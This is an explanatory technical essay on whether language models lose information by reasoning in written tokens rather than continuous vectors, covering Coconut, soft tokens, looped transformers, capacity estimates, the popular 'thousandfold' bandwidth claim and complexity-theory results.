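# Continuous and discrete intermediate computation in language models: what is lost and gained by reasoning in tokens

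## How a language model passes intermediate results forward

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It represents text as tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary, most of them words or parts of words. It produces one token at a time, taking in all the text so far before each new one. On a hard question, it usually does better when it writes intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Like any other text the model writes, these steps are produced as output and then taken back in as input.

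Inside the network, a step exists first as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and becomes a token only at the end. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that skips this conversion and passes the vector itself to the next step. A vector that takes the place of a token is called a continuous thought. Researchers have offered several reasons to expect continuous thoughts to work better than written ones. One is that vectors are more flexible, since they can hold intermediate results that no word expresses and avoid whatever the model loses by settling on a word. How much that matters depends on what a token discards and on what the network carries forward even when it writes tokens, which is a good deal.

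### One step through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, networks that send a vector through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts it. For example, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) used in their experiments for *The Illusion of Superposition?*, has 64 layers, vectors of 5,120 numbers and a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens.

A step starts with a lookup. The model holds a table, the embedding matrix, with one row of 5,120 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The row for the newest token $x_t$ is its embedding, $e(x_t)$, and this row enters the first layer. Each layer then adds something to the vector. Leaving out some normalisation, *Entropy-Gated Latent Recursion* gives the update at layer $\ell$ as follows (*Entropy-Gated Latent Recursion* (2026) uses the same symbols):

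$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \text{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big) + \text{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Here $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state, the vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP term, a small network inside the layer, then uses only $\tilde h_t^{(\ell)}$, the vector at position $t$ after the attention update.

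What leaves the top of the stack is the last hidden state, $h_t$ for short. A second table $W$, again with one row per token, turns it into scores. The score of a token is the product of its row with $h_t$, and the softmax function converts all 151,643 scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_t = \text{softmax}(W h_t)$$

Then the decoding procedure picks a token, either the most likely one (greedy decoding) or one sampled at random from $p_t$. The model looks up that token's embedding and uses it as input to the next step. Suppose "north" has probability 0.55 and "east" 0.45. Greedy decoding picks "north", and the next step receives the same embedding as it would if the probability were 0.99. This reduction of a hidden state to a single token before the next step is the discretisation bottleneck.

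The model keeps more than the token. At every layer, it multiplies the hidden state by two further learned matrices and stores the results, a key and a value, in the key–value cache. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) writes them as linear projections of the hidden state, $k = W_K h$ and $v = W_V h$. When a later position reaches the same layer, its attention compares its own query with the stored keys and takes in a weighted average of the values, with the most weight on those whose keys match best. In a 64-layer model, even a word like "therefore" can therefore leave keys and values at 64 layers that every later position can use without their having been converted into tokens.

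The restriction lies in the direction of travel. As Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Recurrent Transformer*, point out, a layer can look at earlier positions only through what that same layer stored there. If a useful result first appears in the output of layer 40, later positions can use it from layer 41 upwards and never below. A further step that builds on it has to sit higher still, and after 64 layers there is no room left. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) describes decoding as a process with a memory, and its equations make the gap easy to see. Write $C_t$ for the cache and $h_t$ for the last hidden state:

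$$(C_t, h_t) = f(C_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} \sim \text{softmax}(W h_t)$$

The next step takes $C_t$ and $x_{t+1}$ as inputs, but not the last hidden state. The only information from the final layer that reaches the first layer is therefore the identity of one token.

*An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, makes a popular comparison between a language model and a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing thoughts down on paper. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors.) The comparison overstates the memory loss, because the cache stores a lot of information. It is a much better description of how information gets from late layers to early ones, which the post explicitly states happens only through tokens.

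### Three ways to send a vector instead

Write $u_{t+1}$ for the vector that enters the first layer at the next position. In ordinary decoding $u_{t+1} = e(x_{t+1})$, a row of the embedding matrix. The most direct alternative is hidden-state feedback, the design of Coconut:

$$u_{t+1} = h_t$$

In continuous reasoning, the model feeds its entire last hidden state back into the first layer without converting it to a token. A chain of dependent steps can continue for as many positions as the model has.

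Soft tokens keep the vocabulary but skip the choice. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, average the embeddings of all tokens, weighting each by its probability:

$$u_{t+1} = \sum_k p_t(k)\, e(k)$$

In the example above, the next input would be 0.55 times the embedding of "north" plus 0.45 times that of "east". Zhang and colleagues describe this as preserving the full distribution, though in practice they first filter out unlikely tokens, keep only the top few and rescale their probabilities. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues mixed 15 tokens per step. Soft tokens are attractive because they need no training. Zhang and colleagues argue that raw hidden states make poor inputs in models above about 7 billion parameters, because such models usually keep separate embedding tables for input and output, so a last hidden state is unlike the inputs the first layer was trained on. An average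 of embeddings is made of familiar parts but is still unfamiliar as a whole, and a long run of soft tokens can end in repetition. The method therefore ends the reasoning after several confident steps in a row. Soft tokens are also limited geometrically, because a weighted average of word embeddings always lies somewhere between those embeddings, a constraint that doesn't apply to hidden states.

Looped models put the recurrence in another place. They apply the same layers several times before producing a token. *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) divides such a model into an input block $\mathcal I$, a shared block $\mathcal R$ and an output block $\mathcal O$. The input block prepares a starting state $s_0$, the shared block refines it $k$ times, and the output block leads to the scores $z$:

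$$s_i = \mathcal R(s_{i-1}) \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, k, \qquad z = \mathcal H(\mathcal O(s_k))$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the final scoring table. (Some designs also supply the input block's result again at each pass.) If the blocks have $L_{\text{in}}$, $L_{\text{rec}}$ and $L_{\text{out}}$ layers, the vector passes through $L_{\text{in}} + kL_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{out}}$ of them, though the model stores each only once. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, works through a small case: Nanbeige4.2-3B sends each vector through its 22 layers twice, for 44 layer applications. The larger Ouro model, from *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), runs 48 layers four times, which makes 192.

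Looping lengthens the computation before each token, but the model still chooses a token at the end of it. Looping also adds no new way for results from later layers at one position to reach earlier layers at the next. Raschka notes that each pass needs its own cache entries, as if the 44 layer applications were 44 different layers, so the first pass at a new position cannot use what the second pass computed at earlier positions. Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI had built looping into part of Astra, although Raschka, writing shortly after the release, had seen no official confirmation.

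Surveys tend to group these methods by where they add latent steps. *Reasoning Beyond Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) separates methods that add them along the sequence from methods that add them through the layers. Some designs do not fit neatly into either group. In the Latent Recurrent Transformer of Huang and colleagues, the model chooses a token in the usual way and also adds a hidden state from an upper layer of the previous position to the lower layers of the current one. The model thus avoids the bottleneck without giving up tokens, because it passes a vector forward alongside each token.

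### Coconut, step by step

Coconut alternates between two modes. In language mode it is an ordinary language model. A special marker opens latent mode, and another marker closes it. If the opening marker sits at position $i$, the inputs up to a later latent position $t$ are

$$[\,e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i),\; h_i,\; h_{i+1}, \dots, h_{t-1}\,]$$

so the last hidden state at the marker becomes the first continuous thought, the state computed from that becomes the second, and so on until the closing marker, when token embeddings resume. The model's final normalisation keeps the vectors from growing too large to serve as inputs. In latent mode the model does not output any words, although a researcher can still apply $\text{softmax}(Wh_t)$ to a thought to see which tokens it would favour.

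When the trained model answers a question, the opening marker comes straight after the question. To decide when to end the thoughts, Hao and colleagues tried both a small classifier applied to the thoughts and a fixed number of thoughts. The two methods worked about equally well, and they mostly used the fixed number.

Training is harder, because nobody has examples of good continuous thoughts. Hao and colleagues start from written reasoning and remove it in stages, a curriculum adapted from earlier work by Deng and colleagues. One of their arithmetic problems is to find how much a man pays in a year to have his grass cut, if he lets it grow from 2 inches to 4 before each cut, it grows half an inch a month, and each cut costs $100. The written solution has four steps: 4 − 2 = 2, 2 / 0.5 = 4, 12 / 4 = 3, and 100 × 3 = 300.

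In the initial stage, the model trains on all four written steps. In stage one, two continuous thoughts replace the first step, "4 − 2 = 2", and the rest stay in writing. In stage two, four thoughts replace the first two steps. In stage three, six thoughts replace the first three, leaving only the multiplication. A last stage keeps the six thoughts and removes the multiplication, so the model has to give the answer directly after them. The number of thoughts per written step is adjustable, and for logic puzzles Hao and colleagues used one thought per step and six stages.

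At every stage, the training loss covers only the text after the thoughts, not the question or the thoughts themselves. It does not reward a thought for resembling the sentence it replaced, so the model is free to find a better representation than language, as Hao and colleagues emphasize. But the loss also does not require a thought to hold anything the sentence lacked, or to hold anything at all if the model can reach the answer another way.

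Training with continuous thoughts is also slow. When a transformer trains on ordinary text, every token is known in advance, so the model can process all positions in parallel. But it can't compute a continuous thought until it has computed the one before it, so a sequence with $n$ thoughts takes $n+1$ passes, one after another. Hao and colleagues reported that with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Coconut did better than written reasoning on a logic task that requires search, but worse on grade-school arithmetic.

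Strictly speaking, a "continuous" hidden state is as discrete as a token, though much finer, because computers store numbers with finite precision. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran their models in bfloat16, a format with 16 bits per number, so each of the 5,120 coordinates in QwQ-32B's hidden state can take at most 65,536 values. "Continuous" also implies that the step is differentiable, so a small change in a thought produces a small change in what follows, and training can use the slope to work out how the thought should have been different. Picking the most likely token has no useful slope, because a slight shift in the scores usually leaves the choice unchanged, and a shift past a tie makes the output jump.

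### The flexibility conjecture

Early interest in continuous thoughts centred on superposition, the idea that one vector can represent several candidate next steps at once. Hao and colleagues interpreted Coconut's behaviour as superposition, with the model doing something close to a breadth-first search through the possibilities. In April 2026, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested for superposition and found signs of it only in small models that they had trained from scratch. They suggest that the advantage of continuous embeddings "may not be superposition but *flexibility*", because the embeddings can express intermediate computations that match no natural-language token and so avoid the discretisation bottleneck. They leave two further mechanisms for future work: smoother optimisation landscapes, which would make good parameters easier to find in training, and more expressive intermediate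 representations.

This is a conjecture of a few sentences, and none of their experiments tested it. It also combines two separate properties: having content that no word expresses, and not having to choose from a finite list. A model that reasoned in discrete symbols of its own could have the first without the second. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) is about measuring how long a chain of computation a model can run without readable steps. It mentions the "abstract CoT" of Ramji and colleagues, whose tokens are discrete but do not correspond to natural language. One of the definitions it considers would group these models with ordinary written reasoning, but not Coconut.

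Part of the appeal of wordless reasoning comes from neuroscience. Hao and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which the language network, the regions people use to understand and produce speech, stays largely inactive during various reasoning tasks. They also cite a 2024 article by Fedorenko and colleagues arguing that language serves mainly for communication. Zhang and colleagues open with a similar argument. If the imaging results are right, at least one reasoning system does much of its reasoning outside language. That is a reason to try the same in a machine, but little more. A transformer already does most of its computation outside language, in 64 layers of vectors between one token and the next, so the analogy doesn't show that writing a token is where something goes wrong. Nor does it show whether the brain's wordless states are continuous in the relevant sense. And people who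 can reason without words still use pencil and paper for long calculations.

The analogy supports the claim that reasoning can happen without words, but readers can easily mistake it for support for four other claims: that the steps are continuous, that they hold several candidates at once, that they give the model more computation, and that they make training easier. These claims need different evidence, and most of the designs combine these properties in different ways.

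Whether an intermediate result is wordless is separate from whether it is continuous. Abstract tokens are wordless but discrete. A soft token that puts 99% of its weight on "north" is continuous, but for most purposes it is the word "north".

These methods also differ in how they carry several candidates forward at once. A soft token mixes candidates at the input by construction, but later layers may keep only one. Hidden-state feedback allows a mixture but doesn't guarantee it. A written chain of thought can do something similar by listing both options, as in "north or east".

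Extra computation is probably the easiest benefit to mistake for something else, because every added position gives the model another full pass through its layers, whatever the input. Hao and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which Goyal and colleagues improved results on a range of tasks by adding pause tokens, a learned symbol that carries no content and only gives the model more positions to work with. If a model with six continuous thoughts beats one that answers immediately, the six extra passes could explain the improvement. With pause tokens, nothing returns from the last layer to the first, because the cache is one-way and the symbol is always the same. Pause tokens therefore add room for parallel work but, unlike written tokens and continuous thoughts, do not lengthen the chain of dependent steps.

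| Design | Does each step have to be a word? | What returns to the first layer | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | Yes | One token | One pass per token |
| Pause tokens | No | Nothing new | One pass per pause, no longer chain |
| Abstract tokens | No | One token from a non-language vocabulary | One pass per token |
| Soft tokens | No, but made from words | An average of embeddings | One pass per soft token |
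| Hidden-state feedback | No | The last hidden state | One pass per thought |
| Looped model | Not within the loop | The looped state within a position, a token between positions | One run of the shared block per loop |

Of the claims made for continuous thoughts, easier training follows least directly from the mechanism. Hao and colleagues correctly describe the thoughts as "fully differentiable", so gradients from an error in the answer can pass back through every thought in the chain. But having gradients doesn't guarantee that training will find a good solution. When Hao and colleagues dropped the curriculum and trained directly on questions and answers, the model did no better than one with no reasoning steps.

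## How much information is lost when a token is chosen

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one item from a vocabulary of $|\mathcal V|$ tokens settles at most $\log_2|\mathcal V|$ such questions, so a token from QwQ-32B's vocabulary of 151,643 carries at most 17.2 bits. The hidden state behind it is a list of 5,120 numbers, and at 16 bits each they have room for far more:

$$\log_2 151{,}643 \approx 17.2, \qquad 5{,}120 \times 16 = 81{,}920, \qquad \frac{81{,}920}{17.2} \approx 4{,}760$$

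On this count, the model keeps one part in 4,760 when it settles on a word. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) give the argument a general form in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*. Let $x$ be the question, $R$ the reasoning that a full solution requires, and $C$ a written rationale of $N$ tokens. The rationale cannot reveal more about $R$ than its own entropy, which is its average information content, and $N$ tokens have at most $N$ times the entropy that one token can have:

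$$I(R; C \mid x) \le N \log_2 |\mathcal V|$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Now take $T$ latent steps, each made of $g$ vectors of $d$ numbers, with at most $B_{\text{eff}}$ reliable bits per number. If $\tilde L$ is the latent chain rounded to those reliable bits, then

$$I(R; \tilde L \mid x) \le T g d B_{\text{eff}}$$

Both bounds are upper limits, so we can infer little from the gap between them about how much information tokens and vectors actually carry. Chen, Leong and colleagues themselves note that grammar and meaning keep the entropy of real rationales well below the first bound, and that latent states may fill up with noise or spurious correlations. A written step also usually takes more than one token. The upper bound for a single QwQ-32B vector is 238 times the bound for a 20-token sentence.

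Much depends on $B_{\text{eff}}$, which can't be inferred from the number format. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of software tools into vectors, counts only the coordinates that have an effect, $d_{\text{eff}}$, and the number of values $B$ that the model can tell apart in each. By this count, a vector can carry more information than a token when $d_{\text{eff}} \log_2 B > \log_2 |\mathcal V|$. For QwQ-32B, 18 coordinates with two distinguishable values each would be enough. A vector can therefore plausibly carry more than a token, but it is much harder to say how much more.

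The question $x$ fully determines Coconut's continuous thoughts, so running the trained model twice produces the same thoughts, apart from rounding differences. Their entropy given $x$ is therefore zero, as is the entropy of a rationale written with greedy decoding. Sampled text has nonzero entropy given $x$ only because sampling adds randomness. The text before a hidden state already determines everything in it, so discarding the state loses no information in this sense, but later steps may have to repeat the 64 layers of processing that produced it.

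### How much one vector can hold

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a model can read out of one input vector. They froze a language model, put a single trainable vector in front of a passage, and trained that vector for up to 5,000 steps to make the model predict the passage. A passage counted as stored if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens correctly. With Llama-3.1-8B, the longest passage they could store from Project Gutenberg books had 1,568 tokens.

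The model could fill in some of the text from its knowledge of English, because many words in a book are easy to guess and the vector only has to encode what the model can't predict. With randomly chosen words, the limit fell to 792 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured information in bits, as the reduction in the model's total uncertainty about the passage when it was given the vector. This reduction was similar across the kinds of text, at about 4,870 bits for books, 4,770 for recent fan fiction and 4,540 for random words. The vector can hold 65,536 bits, so the model was using about 7% of its capacity.

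The same experiment on other models shows how poor a guide room is:

| Model | Numbers in the vector | Room at 16 bits each | Longest book passage | Bits gained | Share of room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 12,288 | 80 tokens | 396 | 3.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 32,768 | 160 tokens | 793 | 2.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 40,960 | 128 tokens | 740 | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 32,768 | 512 tokens | 2,120 | 6.5% |
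| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 1,568 tokens | 4,866 | 7.4% |

Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B have equally wide vectors, but Llama can recover nearly three times as much information from one. Pythia-2.8B has a wider vector than either and recovers less than both. A model can recover only what the layers above the vector have learned to decode, and Kuratov and colleagues suspect that the quality of pre-training explains the difference.

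Duplicates take up some of the vector's capacity, since different vectors can encode the same text. Kuratov and colleagues started from different random points and reached very different vectors that all reproduced the same passage, while blends of two such vectors reproduced it with errors. The vector's 4,096 numbers also take up more disk space than the 1,568 tokens of ordinary text they encode.

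The 99% standard was also generous, because the model saw the correct text up to each token it had to predict. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) made Llama-3.1-8B continue from its own output instead. Average accuracy on the 1,568-token passages fell from 99.96% to 40%, because an early mistake causes errors in the text after it. They then lengthened each passage one token at a time until the model could no longer reproduce it perfectly. The model reproduced 1,438 tokens on average without error, so the capacity does not depend on the generous standard.

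A model cannot necessarily use the contents of a crammed vector. Tarasov and colleagues put one in front of ordinary test questions. Models did somewhat worse on multiple choice, even with the original passage still available, and failed almost completely when they had to write out their answers. Blocking the vector's interactions in the early layers restored their performance. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vector steers the model toward one particular sequence of outputs and need not contain anything the model can use for other purposes. There is no point in passing on an intermediate result in a chain of reasoning unless the model can use it for other purposes.

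These experiments test only how much information a model can read from a vector. Optimising each vector took up to 20 minutes, whereas a model produces a continuous thought in one pass through the network. Kuratov and colleagues point out that encoders, networks that compress a passage directly, can typically fit no more than about ten tokens into a vector without loss.

Ordinary training also does little to make a hidden state retain detail. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) argues that predicting the next token usually takes only a small part of the preceding text, and that a map from many vectors to one is typically impossible to invert, so there is no guarantee of how much of the input survives. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy of hidden states in Llama-3.2-1B at positions from the 1st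 token to the 1,024th. Within a layer, entropy rose with the length of the text and then levelled off, which suggests a fixed limit on how much information a state can hold. The estimate relies on a second network that turns each state into a binary code, so some of the plateau could be due to that network's own limit. *MUX* (2026) trains directly for retention by requiring each continuous thought to represent a whole span of written reasoning, as a mixture of the span's tokens with weights that depend on their order.

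### What disappears and what stays in the cache

The model keeps more than the 17 bits in the chosen token, because each layer also caches keys and values computed from the state that entered it. At later positions, layer 64, the last layer, can therefore read information about its earlier inputs, but its outputs are not cached. Apart from what the chosen token conveys, the model loses the last layer's own contribution and the probabilities of the tokens it didn't pick.

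This loss is small in bits compared with what the model keeps in its cache. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (Zhou, 2026) gives the size of a standard cache as $2 \cdot d \cdot n_{\text{layers}} \cdot b$ bits per token, with $b$ bits per number. For 64 layers of 5,120 numbers, that is about 10.5 million bits, 128 times the size of the discarded hidden state. Models that share keys and values between attention heads store several times less, but still a lot. By the same measure that gives the factor of 4,760, the discarded state is less than 1% of the size of the standard cache. Neither figure is much use, because the problem is where the stored results can go.

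Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, call these results "depth-frozen" because only higher layers can read them at later positions. They say a model using ordinary decoding can get around this by describing its intermediate state in tokens or by computing that state again.

Putting intermediate information into words often takes few tokens, each of which requires one pass through the model. A model that gives "north" a 55% chance and "east" 45% can write "probably north, otherwise east". In the bound for written reasoning, $N$ has no fixed limit, so enough tokens can match any number of bits. Writing out a complete QwQ-32B hidden state would take at least 4,760 tokens, but no calculation needs the complete state. The lawn-mowing problem, for example, needs only "300". When a result has a short description, the bottleneck makes the reasoning longer, but the model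 can still reach the answer.

However, the result has to remain available until the model has finished describing it. The hidden state that produced the first word is gone by the second. If the result appeared at layer 40, layers 41 to 64 can read it from the cache while the model generates the rest of the description. If the result appeared only at the last layer, the model has to compute it again for each further word. Some results may have no description of reasonable length, so spelling them out would not help. The flexibility conjecture depends on such results existing and mattering, which a bit count cannot show.

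Wang and colleagues tested a wider channel directly. Their model still writes a token at every step, but the next input combines that token's embedding $e_t$ with the previous last hidden state:

$$u_t = W^H h_{t-1} \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

The token acts as a gate. The function $\sigma$ turns the numbers in $W^G e_t$ into values between 0 and 1, which scale the numbers derived from the hidden state one by one ($\odot$). Each token still takes one pass through the layers, so generation does not gain the longer chain of dependent steps that looping adds, and this is therefore a fairly clean test of channel width. In models with a billion parameters, feeding the state back often shortened the written reasoning, as one would expect if some of the words had been storing information. Wang and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

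### Soft tokens and the softmax bottleneck

A soft token keeps the probabilities of tokens that the model didn't pick. In principle, a complete and exact list of 151,643 probabilities would nearly always determine the 5,120 numbers that produced it, and Morris and colleagues, cited by Kuratov and colleagues, recovered some information about a prompt from a model's predictions. But much of that detail is in tiny probabilities, which soft-token methods filter out. With 15 tokens per step, as in the experiments of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, the identities and 16-bit weights come to at most $15 \times (17.2 + 16) \approx 500$ bits. In practice one token usually has nearly all the weight, since the average entropy of the mixture in QwQ-32B was only 0.18 nats, about a quarter of a bit.

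A soft token leaves out everything in the hidden state that has little effect on the next word. For example, a hidden state might contain the reason for preferring north, such as a river blocking the way east. The soft token passes on the preference but not the reason. If later steps need the reason, they have to retrieve it from the cache or compute it again.

The softmax bottleneck is different from the discretisation bottleneck and arises one stage earlier, between the hidden state and the probabilities. The model computes all 151,643 scores as $Wh_t$, from only 5,120 numbers, so it cannot set them independently, and some probability distributions are out of reach whatever the hidden state. As a result, a table of the model's log-probabilities, with a row for every context and a column for every token, has rank at most 5,121. A wider hidden state eases this problem but doesn't help with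 the discretisation bottleneck, where a single token holds too little information to represent the hidden state. Continuous thoughts avoid the discretisation bottleneck during reasoning, but the softmax bottleneck remains because the model still has to score tokens when it answers.

### Why width does not protect a state that shrinks

So far this has been about a single step. Over many steps, a vector can lose its contents without ever becoming a token. Suppose a model updates a state $s$ again and again, and that no update can multiply the distance between two states by more than $L$. Then two states that start apart satisfy

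$$\|s_t - s'_t\| \le L^t\, \|s_0 - s'_0\|$$

Let one state stand for "north" and the other for "east". With $L = 1/2$, every step at least halves the difference between them, which costs each number one bit. If the numbers have 16 evenly spaced bits, the two states are indistinguishable after about 16 steps. With $L = 0.9$ it takes about 105. Extra width is no help, because every coordinate is losing bits at the same rate. (Formats such as bfloat16 space their values more finely near zero, which helps only while the shrinking numbers stay near zero.)

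Zhou builds this into a bound on $n^*$, the number of separate facts that a model can recall with accuracy $1 - \varepsilon$ from a state of $d$ numbers after $T$ steps:

$$n^* \le \frac{d\,b + d\,T \log_2 L}{(1 - \varepsilon)\log_2 |\mathcal V| - 1}$$

For $L < 1$, the second term in the numerator is negative and becomes more so with every step, so in the example above no capacity is left at $T = 16$. For $L > 1$, the formula lets capacity grow without limit. This is impossible for a stored state, because $d$ numbers of $b$ bits each hold at most $d\,b$ bits in total. Stretching keeps old differences visible, but it also magnifies rounding errors.

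Designs that overwrite their state are most at risk from shrinking. A looped model does this within each position, unless it supplies the original input again at every pass. Coconut is safer, because the keys and values from its earlier thoughts stay in the cache. But shrinking also helps keep repeated feedback stable. When Wang and colleagues trained with at most two passes per batch, the feedback became unstable once they repeated it more often than in training. Making 3% of the batches three-pass was enough for it to settle and stay stable through 30 repetitions. A process that settles in this way loses the information about where it started. This does little harm in their design, because the tokens enter again at every pass.

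### The thousandfold claim

The popular version of the capacity argument seems to come from *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development published in April 2025. In the section "March 2027", a fictional company gives its model a memory made of vectors, and a technical note compares the capacity of vectors with that of tokens. A token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 carries 16.6 bits, roughly the size of one 16-bit number. Each vector inside a model contains thousands of such numbers, so feeding the vectors back could transmit "over 1,000 times more information".

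Both the idea and the arithmetic had appeared earlier. *Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021), a prospectus from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called embeddings "strictly more expressive" than words because they can represent any word as well as other things. In February 2025, Kuratov and colleagues calculated that a vector of 2,048 numbers has room for about 1,931 tokens, and they used this as the upper limit against which to measure real models.

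The claim lost some of its qualifications as it spread. *AI 2027* qualifies it with "potentially", explains that attention already passes intermediate results forward, and guesses that AI companies had not adopted the idea because the gain was small relative to the drawbacks in training. Three months later, *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) reports a 2,700-fold "bandwidth gap", calculated from 15 bits per token and 2,560 numbers per vector. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* repeats the figures from *AI 2027* as a measure of total information loss. It gives the counter-argument that tokens may preserve the distinctions between vectors that matter, so that what the model discards is superfluous. It rejects this partly because the loss is so large, but that reason assumes the lost information matters, which is the point in dispute. *What is neuralese?*, an explainer from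 2026, omits the number, keeps the claim that vectors can contain much more than language, and concedes that nobody has really demonstrated the benefits.

The thousandfold figure is arithmetically correct, but it reflects little more than the width of the vector. A token can hold about as many bits as one 16-bit number, so dividing the vector's bits by the token's roughly counts the numbers in the vector, and the answer would be the same if most of them were noise. The survey's 2,560 numbers match the width of Pythia-2.8B, where the measured 740 bits equal about 50 tokens at 15 bits each. For Llama-3.1-8B the equivalent is about 324 tokens. Tokens don't fill their capacity either. The book passages averaged only about 3 bits per token, and one vector did hold more than a thousand such tokens. That supports the order of magnitude for a good model reading a vector that an optimiser has tailored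 to it, but it is very little evidence about the vectors a model produces for itself while reasoning.

By the same arithmetic, feeding back the hidden state should widen the channel a thousandfold or more. The experiment by Wang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this helps. Their models matched or approached ordinary ones trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens, or twice as many in some tests where the model also processed the prompt two or three times. Part of that gain reflects extra computation, because in the training mix that proved stable, a quarter of the batches took more than one pass, for an average of about 1.3 passes.

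## What has been proved about the power of continuous steps

Whether a wider channel lets a model compute anything new is a question for complexity theory, which studies how the time, memory or circuitry that a problem requires grows with the length $n$ of the input. By this measure, it is hard to improve on written chains of thought. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the main results. A transformer with a fixed number of layers, numbers of about $\log n$ bits and no chain of thought can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size (at most some fixed power of $n$) can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Adding about $\log n$ written tokens does not take the transformer outside this class. With polynomially many tokens, it can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{PTIME}$,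 those an ordinary program can decide in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that $\mathsf{PTIME}$ is larger than $\mathsf{TC}^0$, but researchers generally believe it is much larger.

In the proof, a transformer simulates a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape and moves one cell at a time. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step. To find the symbol under the machine's head, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the current position, attends to the last step at which the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote at that step. No vector has to hold the tape because the chain of thought serves as the memory.

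Continuous thoughts cannot add problems to this list, because polynomially many passes through a fixed transformer with $\log n$-bit numbers take only polynomial time, whatever information is carried from one pass to the next. Randomness aside, the theorems in favour of continuous thoughts are therefore about efficiency, usually the number of steps.

Turing machines are also a slow standard of comparison, because they have to move along the tape one cell at a time to reach distant data. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the Word RAM, an idealised computer that reaches any memory cell in one step. Simulating $t$ Word RAM steps through a Turing machine can take about $t^2$ tokens. In the paper's more direct construction, the transformer writes each change to memory into the chain as an address and a value,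 and reads an address by looking up its latest entry. For programs without multiplication or division, this takes about $t \log t$ tokens if $t$ is at least the input length $n$. The transformer's vectors have to widen in proportion to $\log^2 n$.

### Searching a graph with one vector

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) contains the theorem that did most to establish superposition as an explanation. The task uses a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way edges. The model receives the list of edges, a starting node and two candidate destinations, and must name the one candidate that is reachable from the start. Zhu and colleagues proved that a transformer with only two layers can always do this after $D$ continuous thoughts, where $D$ is the graph's diameter, the longest distance between any two connected nodes.

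In their construction, the thought at step $c$ is the sum of the embeddings of all nodes reachable within $c$ steps, scaled to length one. If $R_c$ is that set of nodes, then

$$h_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|R_c|}} \sum_{v \in R_c} e(v)$$

Take six nodes with the edges a→b, a→c, c→d, d→e and f→d. The start is a, and the candidates are e and f. Give each node its own coordinate, so that the embedding of a is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and so on. The thoughts are then:

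| Thought | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

The first layer gathers the source and target of each edge at the position of the marker that ends the edge. The second layer compares the current thought with every source. After the first thought, the sources a and c match with a score of 0.58, while d and f score zero. Attention therefore adds the targets of a→b, a→c and c→d to the thought, which now includes d. The weights in the thought are now uneven, and every other edge has also contributed slightly because attention never gives exactly zero. The MLP sets every coordinate below a threshold to zero and the others to one, and normalisation then scales the result. When the answer marker arrives, the model compares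 the last thought with both candidates and answers e, which scores 0.45, while f scores zero.

A written chain that names one node at a time might go to b, reach a dead end and have to backtrack. Zhu and colleagues compare their $D$ steps with about $n^2$ written steps, which for this graph would be 3 against 36. The $n^2$ figure is an upper bound, based on the best construction they knew of for written chains in a transformer of fixed depth, and they list a lower bound as future work. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) gets the same $n^2$ upper bound for an abstract model with limited bandwidth, by having the chain go through up to $n$ nodes and write a row of $n$ entries for each.

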